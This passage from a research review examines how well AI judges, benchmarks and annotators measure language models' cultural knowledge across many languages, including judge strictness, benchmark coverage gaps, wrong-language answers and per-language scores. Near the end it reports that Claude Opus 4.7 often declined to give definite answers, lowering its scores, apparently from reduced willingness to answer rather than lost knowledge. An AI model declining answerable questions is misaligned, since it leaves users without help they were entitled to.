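The judge's strictness also varied by region. Averaged over the six scales, its scores were 0.45 points below the annotators' for Vietnam but 0.09 above them for Japan. Vietnamese annotators may be more generous than Japanese ones. Either way, the 0.54-point difference is about three times the 0.17-point range that Tan and colleagues report in GPT-5 mini's average quality across ethnic and religious groups and interpret as bias against under-represented communities.

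One published example shows how a list of taboos can mislead a judge. A Christian woman in Malaysian Borneo says her neighbour brought *tuak*, an alcoholic drink, to dinner and now expects a favour in return. The chatbot suggests giving a jar of tuak. The judge gives this advice the lowest score for harmlessness because the list includes serving alcohol to Muslim guests in a mixed village. But the neighbour had brought tuak to dinner, so a local person might well consider it a safe gift.

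### A stricter judge in ten African languages

In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots to teach African languages to English speakers. The lessons cover vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation, with notes on culture. GPT-5.2 judged the answers on four criteria: following the learner's instructions, completeness as a lesson, linguistic and cultural accuracy, and coherence. Native speakers of ten languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Zulu, scored 100 samples per language on the same criteria.

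The native speakers mostly gave higher scores than GPT-5.2. The gap was especially large for completeness and for linguistic and cultural accuracy, and smallest for coherence. Belay and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 underestimates teaching quality and misses cultural and linguistic nuances. The native speakers may also have been lenient. The top mark for accuracy requires flawless, native-sounding language, but a volunteer or colleague checking a sample might give it to any answer without an obvious mistake. A second native speaker's scores would help decide between these explanations, but the published comparison gives only averages, which also can't show whether GPT-5.2 and the native speakers scored the same answers highly.

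Older judges, by contrast, were too generous. GPT-4 scored answers in Indian languages far too high, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored answers about Igbo culture too high. Strictness also varies among newer models. When Tan and colleagues tried 11 judges on their annotated conversations, GPT-5.4 mini scored them 0.76 points lower than people did, and Grok 4.20 scored them 1.10 points lower. Researchers therefore can't apply a standard correction and have to check each judge again for each task.

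The two chatbots that Belay and colleagues trained ranked differently depending on the measure. GPT-5.2 gave the one based on Llama 3 8B an average of 69.9% and the one based on Gemma 3 12B 65.9%. ChrF++, a formula that counts the characters and words an answer shares with a reference answer, scored the Gemma chatbot higher, at 35.9 to 30.0. An answer can be good without resembling the reference, so GPT-5.2's ranking may well be right, but the published human scores don't compare the two chatbots.

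### Stories in English and in local languages

*LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that an automated judge, GPT-4o, was less reliable in English than in the local languages of Indonesia, China and Egypt. Three small models each wrote stories about daily life in these countries, in English and in the local language, with and without extra cultural information. Two annotators per country and GPT-4o scored every story from 1 to 10 for cultural relevance, fluency and coherence.

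The table shows correlations between scorers. A value of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relationship, and a negative value means one scorer tended to prefer what the other disliked. "People" compares the two annotators with each other, and "GPT-4o" compares the model with the annotators.

| Stories about | Language | Relevance: people | Relevance: GPT-4o | Fluency: people | Fluency: GPT-4o | Coherence: people | Coherence: GPT-4o |
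| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indonesia | Indonesian | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Indonesia | English | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| China | Chinese | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| China | English | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Egypt | Arabic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Egypt | English | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

Tonga and colleagues offer two explanations. Some readers prefer concise English and others prefer more elaborate prose, so scores for English stories depend more on taste. Expressions tied to local traditions may also lose nuance in English and sound less natural to some readers than to others.

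A simpler explanation is that the English stories were all fluent. Their average fluency scores from people ranged only from 7.5 to 9.2, whereas some of the models could barely write Arabic. If two scorers make independent errors of the same size, the correlation between them is:

correlation = variance in true quality / (variance in true quality + variance of each scorer's errors)

If two scorers each have an error variance of 1 and true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation between their scores is 9/10, or 0.9. If the standard deviation is half a point, the same scorers have a correlation of 0.25/1.25, or 0.2.

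The Egyptian stories fit this explanation well. For one set of stories, the researchers gave the models facts from Mango, a collection of cultural knowledge. People rated the fluency of the Arabic stories at an average of 1.8 for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.2 for Gemma 2 9B, and GPT-4o rated them at 1.8 and 5.0. In English, people rated Llama higher, at 9.1 to 8.6, while GPT-4o rated Gemma higher, at 7.7 to 7.2. So the high correlations in Arabic show that GPT-4o could tell very bad Arabic from mediocre Arabic. They are weaker evidence that it could judge Egyptian culture, because a barely readable story gets low marks for everything.

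A narrow range of quality can reduce a correlation to about zero, but it doesn't explain a correlation of −0.6. That result fits better with GPT-4o and the annotators favoring different styles of English. GPT-4o's failure is clearer on the English stories about China, because neither explanation applies there. The two annotators agreed quite well on all three criteria, so there were real differences between the stories, but GPT-4o's scores for fluency and coherence were almost unrelated to the annotators' scores.

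### Training a model to find cultural errors

The judges so far were general-purpose models that followed written instructions. Leiter, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ExCAM*, trained models specifically to find cultural errors. ExCAM reads an instruction and an answer, marks the words that are wrong, names the type of error, rates it as minor or major, and explains it. The score is:

score = −(number of minor errors) − 5 × (number of major errors)

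If ExCAM finds no errors, the score is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how certain the model was of its report.

Leiter and colleagues built about 39,000 examples from nine existing datasets, including BLEnD, CulturalBench and CaLMQA. Roughly half are original answers, which they assumed to be free of cultural errors. For multiple-choice questions, they made faulty examples from the wrong options, such as "Christmas" for the most important family holiday in China. For CaLMQA and three other datasets, a language model inserted errors into the text.

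On a test with equal numbers of sound and faulty examples, the best version of ExCAM was right about 80% of the time when judging whether an example contained an error. The best untrained model in the main comparison was right about 68% of the time. In a smaller comparison with GPT-5, ExCAM did significantly better on six of the nine sources, but GPT-5 did better on CaLMQA. Leiter and colleagues suggest this may be because CaLMQA covers many languages.

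The CaLMQA results are also hard to interpret because many of the original answers come from public forums. If a forum user got a date wrong and ExCAM flagged it, the test would count this as a false alarm. The inserted errors also differ from many of the mistakes that native speakers found in chatbots' answers, because the language model that inserted them had to change details without altering the text's length or the country it was about. The training data therefore contains few omissions, which predicted CaLMQA's ratings best, and few answers about the wrong country, such as Rwanda when the question was about Burundi.

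Four annotators checked 100 of the examples with inserted errors, 25 from each of four datasets. Three annotators read each of the 80 English examples, and two read each of the eight German, six Chinese and six Japanese examples, which all came from CaLMQA. They saw the original text beside the altered version and looked up customs they didn't know. The work took each annotator about four to six hours and cost around €340 in total.

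All three annotators found a real cultural error in 94% of the English examples, and all three accepted the explanation of the error in 79%. A majority agreed with the severity label for 96% of the errors labeled major but only 51% of those labeled minor, which they tended to see as more serious.

This mainly validates the training data. The annotators also assessed ExCAM's own explanations, using 90 examples whose inserted error they had accepted. ExCAM detected an error in 67% of these, give or take about 10 percentage points. Its explanations averaged 4.0 out of 5 for similarity to the stored explanations.

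The samples in other languages are far too small to support conclusions. Even if ExCAM were right about all six Japanese examples, its true success rate could be as low as 54%. The study also did not ask people from each culture to judge ordinary chatbot answers, which are what researchers would use ExCAM to judge in practice.

### Ranking chatbots and scoring single answers

A judge can be unreliable on single answers and still rank chatbots much as people do, as GPT-4 did in PARIKSHA. ExCAM found 72% of the errors in one part of its test and wrongly flagged 13% of the sound answers. Suppose it had the same error rates on 1,000 answers from each of two chatbots:

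| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with a cultural error | 100 | 200 |
| Faulty answers flagged | 72 | 144 |
| Sound answers flagged by mistake | 117 | 104 |
| Total flagged | 189 | 248 |

ExCAM correctly ranks A above B, but 62% of the answers it flags for A are fine. A developer could use the totals to choose between the chatbots, but using the flags to warn users about particular answers would annoy them more often than help them. With 1,000 answers from each chatbot, chance would almost never reverse the ranking, but with 100 from each, it would do so about one time in six.

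Averaging over many answers doesn't correct the judge's errors if it is stricter with one chatbot. If chatbot A wrote more about little-known customs and ExCAM wrongly flagged 22% of its sound answers, A would have 270 flagged answers and appear worse than B. Collecting more answers would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Tan and colleagues consider the judge in *CultureConverse* adequate for comparing chatbots overall, though not for deciding what is culturally true. The judge, GPT-5 mini, was also one of the chatbots compared. It came first, 0.17 points ahead of GPT-5.4, and a small preference for its own answers would be enough to put it there. The annotated conversations all seem to come from GPT-5 mini, so they can't show whether it judges its own advice more generously than other chatbots'.

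### Judging both kinds of question

Equal strictness matters just as much when researchers compare question types. Leiter and colleagues note that the 2025 version of CaLMQA relied on automated evaluation. It used VeriScore, which checks the factual claims in a text, and GPT-4, which judged relevance. If VeriScore has more trouble confirming true claims about Burundian kings than about heart disease, it will exaggerate the gap between culturally specific and culturally agnostic questions. It will understate the gap if it misses more false claims about Burundi.

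The four newer studies cannot settle this because, unlike PARIKSHA, none of them compares a judge with people on both types of question.

Researchers could correct for a judge's uneven strictness by having native speakers score a random sample of answers to each type of question. Suppose the judge's average scores are 3.9 for culturally specific questions and 4.1 for agnostic ones. Native speakers score 100 answers of each type, averaging 0.3 points below the judge's scores on specific questions and 0.1 below on agnostic ones. The corrected averages are 3.6 and 4.0, so the gap is 0.4 points instead of 0.2. With three annotators per answer, the sample would cost about $1,500 per language at CaLMQA's rate.

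## Which languages and communities are missing

To check an automated judge in a given language, researchers need questions in that language and native speakers to score the answers. Many languages lack one or both. Some have only questions translated from English, and others have questions originally written in the language, but by a few people who may differ a lot from most speakers.

### An audit of 242 datasets

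Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets. They counted each language in a dataset once, even if several benchmarks reused the dataset. Claude Opus 4.6 read the papers and recorded whether each dataset was a translation, whether native speakers had annotated it, and whether it was culturally grounded, meaning that it reflects the norms and knowledge of the language's speakers. It gave a supporting passage for each judgement, and people reviewed the results. The labels are coarse because each dataset gets a single label for cultural grounding, even if it has thousands of questions in dozens of languages.

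The datasets cover 219 languages, but very unevenly. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets. Uppadhyay and colleagues report that 36% of the languages appear in only one dataset, but the count they give, 48 of 219, is 22%. The ten languages with the most digital resources have tests for a median of 14 of the 15 kinds of task. The 160 languages with the fewest resources usually have tests for one to three, most often translation or text classification.

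| Region | Languages covered | What the audit found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 62 | highest share of natively written material |
| Europe | 45 | among the most dependent on translation, with East Asia |
| South Asia | 43 | among the most culturally grounded, with sub-Saharan Africa |
| The Americas | 14 | lowest share of native-speaker annotators |
| Central Asia | 9 | native-speaker annotators for about half of the entries |
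| Oceania | 2 | almost nothing for a region with over 1,400 languages |

The audit found no languages from the Oceanic branch of Austronesian, which includes Fijian, Samoan and Tongan. CaLMQA has questions in all three, so it evidently wasn't among the 51 benchmarks the audit covered. Material in these languages is rare, but there is more of it than the audit found.

### Why Africa has the most native material

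Of all the entries, 56% are translations from English, 36% are natively written and 8% are partial adaptations. Of the datasets themselves, however, 53% are original and 35% are translated. These figures imply that a translated dataset covers, on average, more than twice as many languages as an original one. Adding a language to a translated dataset only requires translating the existing English questions, whereas an original dataset needs new writers for each language.

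Sub-Saharan Africa is an exception because researchers built datasets for particular African languages from scratch. Uppadhyay and colleagues attribute the region's high share to AfroBench, IrokoBench and MasakhaNER, although IrokoBench is a surprising choice because its mathematics questions are translated from an English set. Their selection of benchmarks probably raised the share too, since they deliberately included community projects for under-represented languages, and the three examples they give are all African.

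Native material also doesn't always contain questions for a chatbot. MasakhaNER, for example, tests whether software can find the names of people, places and organisations in a text. A language could have several datasets like this and still have none that test whether a chatbot can explain a local funeral custom.

The audit is less convincing on cultural grounding. It attributes the high rates in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia to community projects such as CulturalBench, Samiksha and TUMLU. Samiksha is Indian, but CulturalBench is in English and covers 45 regions, and TUMLU covers Turkic languages, so none of the three explains the African result.

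### Answers in the wrong language

Before anyone judged the quality of CaLMQA's answers in 2024, Arora and colleagues ran software checks on them. An answer failed if it was in the wrong language or repeated a passage of at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) four or more times in a row. The averages below give every language equal weight.

| Model | Wrong language | Repetition | Neither fault |
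| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.6% | 0.3% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.5% | 1.5% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 2.8% | 92.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 32.6% | 12.7% | 57.8% |
| Aya-13B | 21.6% | 52.3% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |

The seventh model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, had the lowest rates of both faults, at 0.8% and 0.05%, but these rates were misleading. For many questions in low-resource languages, including Faroese, Tongan and Tswana, it returned only an error message, which is neither repetitive nor in the wrong language.

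Other models did reply but gave no answer. Nearly a third of Mixtral's replies in low-resource languages, and none in the larger languages, contained words such as "sorry" or "understand", typically in an apology for not knowing the language. Llama 3 70B often named the user's language in English, as in "I see you're speaking in Balochi!", then continued in English.

Afar was the worst case. About 2.6 million people speak it, in Ethiopia, Djibouti and Eritrea, but there was no Afar Wikipedia. Most models answered in Afar only 24% to 32% of the time. Aya-13B reached 36% but often repeated itself. Native speakers had written 25 questions in Afar, and the percentages are all multiples of four, so the range is probably six to eight answers out of 25. The sample is small, but the failure is too large to be due to chance.

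The result also casts doubt on the Afar version of the culturally agnostic questions, because GPT-4 Turbo translated them. A model that so rarely managed to answer in Afar may well have translated badly into it. If it did, comparing the two kinds of question in Afar would mean comparing questions written by a native speaker with poor machine translations.

### Languages that the software could not recognise

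To test the language detectors, Arora and colleagues ran them on the questions, whose language was already known. The detectors recognised every question in 14 languages and at least 90% in five more. They recognised only 36% of the Kirundi questions and mistook most of the rest for Kinyarwanda. They recognised none of the questions in Balochi, Hiligaynon or Papiamento.

The researchers therefore left these four languages out of the table above. They estimate that the four have about 30 million speakers in total. The Kirundi annotator checked the language of 60 answers by reading them, but nobody did this for the other three languages. Llama's greeting to the Balochi speaker showed that the chatbot had identified a language that the detectors could not.

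An average over the remaining languages probably makes the models look better than they were, because a language with too little text to train a detector may also have too little to train a chatbot.

### Newer results

AI developers can now work in some of CaLMQA's languages. *Kakugo* (2026) uses a large model to write training material for small ones in 54 low-resource languages. The researchers looked for languages the large model could write reliably, and their choices include Faroese, Papiamento, Samoan and Kirundi (under the name Rundi). But producing training text is a lower standard than giving correct answers about Burundi. Afar, Fijian and Hiligaynon are not on the list, though this doesn't show that the large model failed in them.

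Models still write in the wrong language when asked for text in a small enough language. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies* (2026), researchers asked models for text in six languages and measured the share of words from other languages. With a plain request, the share was about 2% in the better-resourced languages but 84% in Hitu, a language of eastern Indonesia. Adding a few examples to the request reduced the Hitu figure to 61%, and supplying words from a dictionary reduced it to 6%. Much of the failure was evidently a lack of vocabulary, although using Hitu words doesn't guarantee a good Hitu sentence.

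Models can perform very differently on languages that are both labelled "low-resource". *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) reports human ratings of translations into two West African languages. GPT-4o Mini scored highest for Hausa, at 4.46 out of 5, but scored only about 1 for Fongbe, where Gemini 2.5 Flash led with 2.20. A good result in Hausa is therefore little help in choosing a chatbot for Fongbe speakers.

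### Who the annotators are

Of the 51 benchmarks in the audit, only 8 report details such as where their annotators came from, and 17 disclose how much the annotators were paid. Researchers created most of the datasets themselves.

*CulturALL* is unusually open about its annotators. It contains 2,610 questions in 14 languages, and its 15 annotators, all volunteers from universities and industrial laboratories, wrote and reviewed questions. (GPT-4o scored the models' answers.) Eleven were native speakers. The other four were Chinese nationals who worked in languages they had studied:

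- Korean, after ten years of study;
- Spanish, after eight years of study;
- English, after twenty years of study and five years living abroad;
- Japanese, after ten years of study and one year in Japan.

The paper says that annotators who were not native speakers had lived and studied among speakers of the language for more than five years. Its list of annotators doesn't support this for Japanese, and gives no period of residence for Korean or Spanish. Someone who has studied Spanish for eight years can write a correct sentence and look up a visa rule, but it is much harder to learn from study which remark would sound rude at a family dinner in Lima.

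Chinese had two annotators and every other language had one. The annotators reviewed one another's work, but the list has no second Khmer specialist, so a reviewer of the Khmer work may have had to rely on GPT-4o's English translation.

The sources of the questions also had a Chinese slant. Besides using annotators' experience and older datasets, the researchers searched the Chinese social media app Xiaohongshu, in Chinese, for posts about each country. GPT-4o translated the 3,518 pages they found into each country's main language and drafted questions from them. Xiaohongshu posts about Serbia, for example, are more likely to describe things Chinese visitors noticed than everyday knowledge that Serbs take for granted.

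*The GaoYao Benchmark* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark from Huawei, extended BLEnD's everyday questions from 16 cultures to 34. Three native speakers from each new culture answered from their own experience, without using AI or a search engine, and could mark a question as having no clear answer. The researchers discarded about 41% of the raw answers. The annotators were full-time language professionals, such as translators and technical writers, so their idea of an ordinary lunch or a normal working day may not be typical.

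CaLMQA's question writers and annotators had to know English and find the work on a freelancing or crowdwork site. The researchers required English because they had to read what the workers wrote, but this excludes everyone who speaks only Kirundi or Fijian. Those people have the most to gain from a chatbot in their own language, because they can't switch to English when it fails. PARIKSHA recruited through a company that focuses on rural and marginalised workers, but kept no record of who took part.

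### What one annotator can represent

One careful native speaker can tell whether an answer is in Kirundi, whether it is grammatical and, with a good reference, whether it explains King Ntare's name correctly. Competent speakers should mostly agree on these judgements. But the answer to a question about what people usually do may depend on the annotator's age, where they live and their family's wealth.

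Suppose 70% of a language's speakers follow one wedding custom and 30% follow another, and each annotator accepts only the custom they know. A single annotator chosen at random will favour the more common custom 70% of the time, a majority of three 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. These gains depend on choosing annotators independently. Three colleagues from the same city may all know the same custom, in which case the second and third add almost no information.

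A majority vote can also be the wrong method when customs differ within a community. If seven in ten users follow one custom, a chatbot that describes only that custom will mislead the other three. For such questions, recording each annotator's background and keeping all the answers, as BLEnD does with its list of accepted answers, is more useful than asking for a single verdict.

Languages spoken in several countries are harder to cover, because even a question about school holidays can have several right answers. Pashto speakers, for example, live mainly in Afghanistan, Pakistan and Iran, and Tswana speakers in Botswana, South Africa and Zimbabwe. In *CulturALL*, one Moroccan was responsible for Arabic. For questions adapted from CulturalBench, *CulturALL* paired Arabic with six countries, from Morocco to Iraq, and Spanish with seven. It paired Fiji, Nigeria and Papua New Guinea with English,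 so a question about Fiji can add a country to a benchmark's coverage without testing Fijian.

### Scores by language

None of the three newer benchmarks, CulturALL, GaoYao and MSQA, includes any of CaLMQA's twelve low-resource languages. Only MSQA combines natively written questions with models from 2026. Chen and colleagues score each model with an F-score, which combines the share of all questions it answers correctly with its accuracy when it gives a definite answer:

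F = 2 × correct × accuracy / (correct + accuracy)

| Language | Questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 84 | 79.7 | 66.5 | 67.8 | 55.1 |
| Russian | 92 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| English | 151 | 74.9 | 58.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 |
| Korean | 86 | 73.9 | 62.4 | 56.4 | 45.8 |
| Thai | 95 | 71.0 | 58.5 | 51.0 | 49.5 |
| Portuguese | 80 | 70.7 | 59.4 | 50.0 | 59.0 |
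| Malay | 82 | 70.4 | 51.8 | 39.6 | 37.9 |
| Spanish | 80 | 68.2 | 54.8 | 63.9 | 56.1 |
| Indonesian | 81 | 62.9 | 45.4 | 48.5 | 43.1 |
| Chinese | 150 | 56.8 | 44.5 | 43.9 | 50.9 |
| Japanese | 83 | 52.8 | 48.0 | 35.5 | 34.9 |

The questions differ in each language, and Chen and colleagues say that the Thai and Portuguese sets are easier, while the Japanese set has more difficult questions about history and belief. With about 80 questions per language, a score near 55 also has a margin of error of roughly 11 points either way. Higher scores in Thai than in Japanese therefore don't show that these models know Thailand better than Japan.

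Comparing models within a language avoids the problem of uneven difficulty, because they all answered the same questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was 6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 in Chinese but 17 points behind it in Korean. Uneven difficulty can't produce that reversal, so the two models probably differ in what they know about the two countries. Marking errors also probably don't explain the larger gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers, and people who checked 600 of its decisions in nine languages agreed with 98% of them.

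A model can get a low F-score by declining to answer questions, even when it knows the answers. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai, which Chen and colleagues describe as a collapse, but it often declined to give a definite answer. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions and gets a share *r* of those right, its F-score is 2*ar*/(1 + *a*). With *r* set to Opus 4.7's overall accuracy of 64.5%, answering just one question in ten would give a score of about 11.3 in Chinese. Its predecessor scored 43.9, so it is more likely that Opus 4.7 became less willing to answer than that it suddenly lost knowledge about China.

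The language scores in *CulturALL* are harder to interpret. The models date from 2025, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, scored 44.5% overall. Serbian was among the easier languages and Japanese among the harder ones. But annotators deliberately made easy questions harder, and one person was responsible for each of these languages, so a low score may only mean that the annotator was good at making questions hard.

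In GaoYao, Liu and colleagues also tested models from 2025. The best scores were highest in Western European languages and much lower in low-resource languages of South Asia and Africa. Each language's score was an average of all its tests, but not every language had the same tests. For example, only Chinese and Spanish had two cultural tests on which the typical model scored about 90, which could raise their averages. Much of the material was also first written in English, so the pattern reflects the models' command of the languages more than their knowledge of the places.

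### Gaps in the models and gaps in the tests

When one model scores much lower than another on the same native questions, the low score suggests a gap in that model. On the Malay questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.6, so much of the information Claude lacked was available for a model to learn. The wrong words in Hitu also reflect a gap in the models, but a more basic one.

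Scarce text partly explains which languages are missing. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) gives each language's share of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. English made up 43.37% of a 2025 release, Hindi 0.20% and Yoruba 0.0009%. The release had about 48,000 times as much English as Yoruba, although tens of millions of people speak Yoruba.

Web search supplies little of the missing knowledge. It raised GPT-5.2's score on MSQA by only 4 to 5 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's on *CulturALL* by 6.6. Local sources may be hard to find or may not be online.

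We don't know how well current models write Afar, Balochi or Hiligaynon, because the 2024 results for Afar are out of date and there were never any usable results for the other two. Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Turkish are missing from MSQA, but that is a much smaller problem because other tests cover them.

Developers also leave existing tests unused. Uppadhyay and colleagues checked the reports that accompanied 23 model releases between 2024 and 2026. Eight gave no multilingual results, and hardly any used natively written datasets such as AfroBench or MILU, an Indian one.

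CaLMQA's public dataset has 155 natively written questions in the three neglected languages: 25 in Afar, 65 in Balochi and 65 in Hiligaynon. Its annotators earned $2.50 per answer. At that rate, a first retest, with one native speaker judging a current model's answer to each question, would cost about $390.
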